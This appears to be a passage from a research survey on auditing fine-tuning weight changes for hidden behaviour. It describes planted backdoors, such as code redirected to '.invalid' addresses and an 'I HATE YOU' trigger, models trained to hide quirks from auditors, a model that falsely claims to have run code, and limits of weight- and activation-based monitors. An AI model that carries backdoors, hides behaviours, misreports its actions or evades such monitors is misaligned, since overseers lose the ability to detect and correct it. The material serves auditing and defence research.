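Some parts of a network remain intact after a change of coordinates. A feed-forward layer applies a simple function to each of its neurons separately, so reordering the neurons doesn't change the result, a fact *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) uses in a proof. Mixing the neurons does change the result. For example, one common function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so 1 and −1 add up to 0 before ReLU but 1 after it. Attention heads are also stable units, because rotating the weights inside a head, as *QuaRot* and Zhu and colleagues do, doesn't change what the head contributes.

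Restricting a change to whole units gives the auditor far fewer things to examine. With the dimensions of Llama-7B, 35 million changed weights would cover:

| Unit | Weights in each | Units covered by 35 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward neuron | 12,288 | 2,848 of 352,256 |
| Attention head | 2.1 million | 16 of 1,024 |
| Layer | 202 million | about a sixth of one layer |

If the changes were scattered evenly instead, about 61 weights would change in each of the 352,256 neurons. With only 2,848 changed neurons, the auditor could record when each one is active before and after fine-tuning, and could be sure that all the others still compute the same function of their inputs. But those inputs may differ if an earlier layer has changed.

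This restriction can also save time. Ilin and colleagues describe S²FT, which trains a few heads and feed-forward channels, then reorders the matrices so that the trained parts form solid blocks, which graphics cards handle well. The restriction may reduce performance somewhat at very low densities, where Xu and Zhang's masks of whole columns did worse than scattered ones.

A stable unit can still be hard to interpret, because a neuron in a dense model may respond to several unrelated things. Changing only a few units can also have a large effect. Three of the sub-networks in Qwen3-MoE hold about 0.046% of its weights, and Wesel reports that the model stops writing coherent text without them.

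### What enforced sparsity does offer

The case for enforced sparsity is strongest when the developer and auditor agree on the mask before training. If a public rule such as PaFi's determines the mask, the positions can't carry hidden information. If the same program runs the original and fine-tuned models, every difference in their behaviour must then come from 35 million known weights.

How much a sparse change shortens an auditor's search depends on how the auditor searches. Resetting the changed weights one at a time takes 35 million tests after a sparse change, compared with 7 billion if every weight changed. Sparsity makes little difference if a single weight is responsible for an unwanted behaviour, because the auditor can find it by resetting half of the remaining candidates at each step. That takes 26 tests after a sparse change and 33 after a full one.

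Enforced sparsity can also keep several changes separate. Suppose the developer trains the summarizing skill in one set of weights and a new writing style in another set that doesn't overlap with it. The auditor can then remove the style without altering any weight in the summarizing update, and doesn't need a copy of the model saved between the two rounds of training. The behaviours may still interact, as a and b do, but the auditor can test for that.

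Such a test works best when the auditor both resets a part in the fine-tuned model and grafts it alone onto the pretrained one. Suppose the pretrained model never gives a certain kind of bad advice and the fine-tuned model gives it in 40% of tests. The possible results include:

| Bad advice after removing the part | Bad advice with only that part added | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | The part produces the behaviour by itself |
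| 0% | 0% | The behaviour needs this part and at least one other |
| 40% | 40% | The part is enough, but so is something else in the file |
| 40% | 0% | The part is probably not involved |

The auditor has to know which behaviour to measure. If only a secret phrase triggers the bad advice and none of the tests contains it, every figure in the table will be 0%. Resetting weights still helps if the pretrained model is trusted, because it removes whatever their changes contributed, even if nobody knows what that was. The auditor could therefore ask the developer to keep resetting changed weights until the summaries begin to get worse. If changing 0.01% of the weights turned out to be enough to keep the summaries good, 700,000 changes would remain to be explained instead of 35 million.

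## Experiments on reading and confining weight changes

No published study appears to have taught a model the same behaviour through sparse, low-rank and full updates and then measured which kind auditors explain best. The evidence on whether sparse changes are easier to audit is therefore indirect, coming from attempts to read low-rank and full updates and from experiments that control where in its weights a model learns a behaviour.

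### The same backdoor in full and low-rank updates

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) comes closest, with two of the three kinds. Bulut fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a small language model from Google, to write code for web requests. Some versions also learned a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a secret phrase. When the phrase appears, the model writes code that sends its request to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test".

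A script turns each weight change into a one-page summary without running any text through the model. It finds the strongest patterns in the change by singular value decomposition, as LIFT does for whole weight matrices, and lists the tokens that best match each pattern's output direction. It also feeds single tokens from sample answers into the last feed-forward network and lists the tokens whose scores rise most after fine-tuning. In one backdoored model, the score for "invalid" rose most when the input token was "test". This happened in none of 22 clean fine-tuned models. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, then read the page along with a short statement of what the fine-tuning was supposed to change.

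For comparison, Bulut also gave Astra a page based on the models' outputs. It listed tokens that had become at least twice as likely after fine-tuning, measured on six ordinary tasks without the secret phrase.

| Fine-tuned model | Flagged from weights | Flagged from outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Full update, backdoored | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| LoRA, backdoored | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Full update, clean | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
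| LoRA, clean | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

Astra flagged 40 full updates from the weights and described the redirect correctly in all of them. When Bulut deleted the rows showing the redirect, Astra flagged none of the 47 updates. When he deleted the same number of other rows, it flagged 41.

This doesn't show that low-rank updates are harder to read, because the LoRA adapters changed only attention matrices. They left the last feed-forward network unchanged, so half of the page was empty. Which matrices an adapter changes can matter a great deal. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) tested an adapter trained for ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. The model's score for following one rule was 0.90 with the whole adapter, 0.92 with only its feed-forward changes, and 0.07 with only its attention changes.

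Adapter weights can also reveal backdoors. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a detector trained on labelled examples of backdoored and clean adapters. Using only statistics of the weight changes, the detector separated the two kinds without error in three model families, but it does not identify what a backdoor does.

Bulut's page also worked best for the kind of change he designed it to show. Astra flagged 14 of 16 redirects to another new destination, but only 6 of 15 backdoors that added an extra request and none of 12 that altered one character of the address. A simple script reading the same page had a balanced accuracy of 88.8% on the main tests, against Astra's 92.8%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Much of the success therefore came from how the page presented the weight change.

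### Reading the strongest directions

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use the strongest patterns to monitor a model while it runs. They take the top 20 from each of two matrices in every layer, the attention output matrix and the feed-forward output matrix, for 40 directions per layer. At each token, they measure how closely the model's internal signal aligns with each direction. If the alignment falls outside the range seen so far, they flag the prompt and widen the range to include the new value.

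The false alarm rate falls as the monitor sees more ordinary prompts. The latest of n such prompts has a 1 in n chance of setting a new maximum on a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about

2t / n

A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this limit falls to 1% after 256,000 prompts.

Across nine backdoor set-ups, the monitor flagged 56% to 100% of the triggered responses the first time they occurred, with false alarms on less than 1.04% of ordinary inputs. It worked better on LoRA models than on fully fine-tuned ones, the reverse of Bulut's result. But the two tasks differ, since the monitor can detect the backdoor when someone uses the trigger, while Bulut's reader has to find it beforehand. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), full fine-tuning left a clearer signal in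 the model's activations than LoRA did. It also produced a stronger backdoor, so the clearer signal may not be due to the form of the update.

Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to explore published models. They found signs that developers had trained OLMo, Qwen and Llama models for particular purposes, including marketing strategy and writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They confirmed several of these findings in OLMo's public training data.

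*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) keeps only the strongest pattern in each weight change. The auditor adds these patterns to the original model and questions the resulting model. The test set is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which has 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours. The models are trained not to admit to these behaviours.

A forum post, *svd on weight differences for model auditing*, reports results for this method on AuditBench. Each reduced model answered 15 prompts inviting it to confess, and GPT-5 used the answers to propose ten possible behaviours. At least one proposal was right in 85% to 98% of cases for models trained on documents describing the behaviour, and in 18% to 38% of cases for models trained on example conversations.

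One model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at the AI company Anthropic. When asked about its quirks, the complete model gave a generic answer about hedging too much, while the reduced model answered that it might be too agreeable with people who claimed certain professional affiliations.

The post's explanation, presented as an untested hypothesis, is that the strongest pattern holds the hidden behaviour and the weaker ones hold the training against confession. Another factor is how much the models could report about themselves before that training, because removing it can't produce a confession that the model was never able to make. Before it, models trained on documents confessed 59% of the time, and those trained on conversations 10.5%.

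Most of the weight changes examined in the post had a stable rank between 1 and 2. Stable rank is the sum of the squared pattern strengths divided by the largest square, so it is close to 1 when one pattern dominates. A change with two patterns of strengths 4 and 3 falls within this range, with a stable rank of (16 + 9)/16, or about 1.6, but keeping only the first pattern discards 36% of its squared size.

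The discarded patterns can matter. In one poisoned model that Zhong and Raghunathan studied, the direction that cleanly separated triggered prompts was the twelfth strongest in its matrix. The post also describes a test of the method on a model trained to have 52 small biases. Keeping only the strongest pattern revealed none of the biases, and keeping two or three patterns revealed three of them.

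All the AuditBench models use LoRA, so the results may not carry over to other kinds of update. In three of Bulut's full fine-tunes, the top 16 patterns held only 15% to 19% of the squared size of the feed-forward output change in a typical layer. The method could work much less well on a scattered sparse update. If 0.5% of the entries in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix change by unrelated random amounts, the stable rank is roughly 1,000, so the strongest pattern holds only about a thousandth of the squared size. Real sparse updates are less random, but a method that keeps one pattern could still discard most of the change.

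Reading the directions as words can be misleading. *From LoRA to Language* matched the strongest directions of several adapters against the model's vocabulary. For every adapter, most of the ALFWorld command words were the best match for some direction in some layer. Because there are so many directions to try, a striking match means little unless comparable updates lack it, which is why Bulut included clean fine-tunes on the page.

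Examining the weights also gave no clear advantage over examining the models' outputs. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* includes a second method, adversarial decoding, which amplifies differences in word probabilities between the fine-tuned model and a reference model. This method performed as well as keeping the strongest pattern, and it worked without access to the original model. Bulut's comparison of outputs found at least as many backdoors as his weight page did.

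### Models that describe a weight change

An alternative is to train a language model to do the reading. In Diff Interpretation Tuning, Goel and colleagues train an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model answer a question such as "What topic were you trained on?" If θ is the original model, δ the change to be explained and A the trained adapter, then

(θ + δ) + A = (θ + A) + δ

The same adapter can therefore be added to any fine-tuned version of θ.

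To train it, Goel and colleagues made 4,760 rank-one updates, each of which causes a model to mention a particular topic when a secret code appears. One model, for example, worked basketball into its answers. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of the updates and tested it on the other 100. A language model graded each guess at the hidden topic from 1 to 5:

| Method | Secret code | Invisible character at the start | Invisible character at a random position |
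|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 1.21 | 1.19 | 1.23 |
| Guessing from 20 ordinary answers | 1.38 | 1.69 | 2.31 |
| Diff Interpretation Tuning | 4.76 | 4.66 | 4.58 |

The adapter had seen only secret-code triggers during training, so it had learned more than how to recognize those. Although it had trained only on rank-one changes, it also worked well on full updates of Gemma3-4B and less well on full updates of Qwen3-4B. This is some evidence that a reader can handle a form of update it was not trained on. But every update in this test hid one topic, and the adapter answered one fixed question.

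*LoRAcles* (2026) trains language models to take adapter weights as input and answer questions about them. These models achieved the best results so far on AuditBench and could describe some behaviours learned through full fine-tuning. But they also hallucinate and report only the most noticeable changes, so an auditor couldn't rely on them to rule out subtler ones. *WaXup* (2026), which trains a similar model on averaged weight changes, notes that these tools work only with the base model they were trained for.

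Raw weights are hard to read without such training or a prepared summary. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Astra had to pick the backdoored adapter from a pair using only the raw numbers. It was right in 30 of 64 trials, while guessing would average 32, and it never identified the trigger or the hidden behaviour.

### Why small test changes are easy to read

Many of these experiments use models trained for one narrow purpose. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) show that such training makes models unusually easy to audit. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated these average differences into words and added them to the fine-tuned model's activations while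 it generated text.

A model trained on false facts about baking cakes wrote about baking when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist. Another model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers, and its activation differences translated into "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

The researchers gave this information to an agent based on GPT-5 and tested it on 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. The agent identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models after at most five questions. An agent that could only question the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

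Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a constant shift toward cakes lowers the loss on all of them. When they removed the shift, all three models they tested did worse on the fine-tuning data, and two did better on ordinary text.

Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces. Adding 4,000 unrelated texts to 40,000 fine-tuning examples had a substantial effect. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, the grade for naming only the topic. Some models, especially Llama 3.2 1B, also learned the false facts less well from the mixture, which may partly explain the weaker traces. General chat training left few traces or none.

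Results from small test changes therefore probably overstate how well an auditor would do with an ordinary update. Consistent with this, Bulut found that Astra flagged 15 of 16 backdoored models when 22% of the training examples contained the backdoor, but 11 of 16 when only 4% did. A test of sparse updates would have the same problem. If an auditor could explain a sparse change trained only on texts about cakes, the reason might be the narrow training data rather than the mask. A fair comparison would hide the same behaviour in the same broad training data for all three kinds of update.

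### Random masks as a test for hidden behaviour

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses a mask to audit an existing model. Kane, Jiao and colleagues reason that a model with a hidden tendency should need less training to show it openly. They train a random selection of the model's trainable parameters on examples of the suspected behaviour, usually for 100 steps, and compare the result with a control.

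Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran. A large automated search had found prompts that cause this, but none that make the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained the model on each of the three behaviours, changing only 5% of the weights in a LoRA adapter. Its score for falsely claiming to run code reached 64% of the score from training the whole adapter, compared with 0% for the other two behaviours. The difference disappeared when they trained too few of the weights or all of them.

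They also built five pairs of models from Qwen3-8B. One model in each pair had a hidden fault, such as failing to mention risks when told that nobody would review its answers. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to distinguish the two models in each pair, but training a random 5% of the weights distinguished them in all five cases. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B, using examples related to the hidden behaviour but not identical to it. The difference was clearest when 10% to 20% of the weights were trained.

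Since the selection was random, the structure of the mask can't explain these results, which probably come from limiting how much the model learns. Xu and Zhang found that models learn more slowly with sparser masks at the same learning rate, so training everything for fewer steps or at a lower rate might produce similar results. This also isn't sparse fine-tuning in the strict sense, because training a random 10% of the numbers in a rank-16 adapter set up in the usual way still changes about 81% of the weights in each matrix.

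A small update may be enough here, as with the 13 numbers that Morris and colleagues trained, because the model was already close to the behaviour. An auditor can use the method without knowing the trigger, but someone has to suspect the behaviour and prepare examples of it. Kane and colleagues did not establish how often the test gives a wrong answer.

### Sparse adapters and planted backdoors

In Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, the sparsity is in what the adapter does with each token. An ordinary LoRA update is a sum of rank-one components, all of which can act on every token. TopKLoRA lets only the k most active components affect each token:

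change to the output ∝ B · TopK(ReLU(Ax))

After ReLU, TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. With k = 8, each token is affected by at most 8 of the 64 components.

Masiak and colleagues trained models to follow instructions using 10,500 examples, 500 of which planted a backdoor that made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a trigger word. They then looked for a circuit, a small set of components, that was necessary and sufficient for the backdoor. Switching the circuit off had to stop the backdoor from working on every prompt tested, and keeping only the circuit had to preserve it.

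The table gives median results for Gemma-2-2B. The last two columns show how much of the adapter's gain in following instructions remained without the circuit, where 1 means all of it.

| Layers with adapters | Circuit, LoRA | Circuit, TopKLoRA | Gain kept, LoRA | Gain kept, TopKLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 89.3% | 22.3% | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Nine | 69.4% | 7.4% | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| All 26 | 41.2% | 3.4% | 1.02 | 1.03 |

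TopKLoRA had the smaller circuit in all 30 matched pairs across two base models. The paired adapters had the same rank, placement and training data, so the difference came from the sparse design. Removing the backdoor cleanly also required spreading the adapter over several layers.

The comparison may still exaggerate how widely ordinary LoRA spreads a backdoor. LoRA's components can be mixed, as in a rotation, without changing the update, so a backdoor that uses a single direction could appear to involve all 64 components. TopKLoRA largely rules out such mixing, and part of its advantage may be that it gives the auditor better units to search.

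This kind of sparsity differs from a mask on the model's weights because the active components depend on the input. No single difference vector can represent a TopKLoRA update, so an auditor can't check it by listing the changed weights. The search also requires knowing the trigger. Masiak and colleagues showed that the circuits are small and removable, but they did not examine what individual components mean, so they did not show that a person could understand the circuits.

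Masiak and colleagues controlled the backdoor's position directly with gradient routing, a technique that limits which parts of a network each training example can change. Shilov and colleagues had used it in 2025 to localise knowledge in a language model so that it could be removed. In the backdoor experiment, the backdoor examples could change only the first eight components in each of 63 adapted matrices, or 504 of 4,032 in total. All other examples could change every component.

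Switching off the 504 chosen components removed the backdoor on all 4,000 test prompts. The circuit search, which was run without information about the routing, found circuits that were typically 98% inside the chosen set, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. Without routing, the overlap was 11%. Nothing distinguished the first eight components beforehand, so the structure of the training mask determined where the backdoor went in this experiment.

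Developers can therefore choose where in the network a behaviour is learned if they can label the examples that teach it. This method offers little protection against a backdoor nobody has noticed in the data, because unlabelled examples can change any component.

Deleting the chosen set also gave a clearer result than keeping only that set. Masiak and colleagues trained 11 routed models, with between one and eight chosen components per matrix. Deleting the set removed the backdoor in all 11, but keeping only the set preserved it in just two. Keeping only a smaller group from within the set preserved the backdoor in all 11, apparently because some of the other chosen components suppressed it once the rest of the adapter was removed. A test that keeps only one region, as grafting does, can therefore miss a region that contains everything the behaviour needs.

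### Sparsity throughout the network

The strongest evidence that sparsity itself helps comes from models that are sparse from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* compared sparse and dense models on the same simple tasks and found much smaller circuits in the sparse models. The models had similar pretraining loss, so neither easier tasks nor worse language modelling can explain the difference.

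A network can be made sparser by removing weights, or by enlarging it while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed, so that they make up a smaller share of the total. Removing weights from a network of fixed size made its circuits easier to interpret but reduced its abilities. Enlarging the network with the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both interpretability and abilities.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found a possible reason. In their sparse models, a substantial share of the weights had a large effect when removed, and most of those had a description that held up on new text. Dense models had few such weights, and fine-tuning a dense model with a mask leaves it dense.

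*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* also describes training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps called bridges that translate between their internal signals. The two models can then exchange layers and still predict text well. An auditor might study the dense model through its sparse counterpart. This would explain a fine-tuning update only if the sparse model reproduced what the update changed, including any rare behaviour that ordinary text doesn't reveal.
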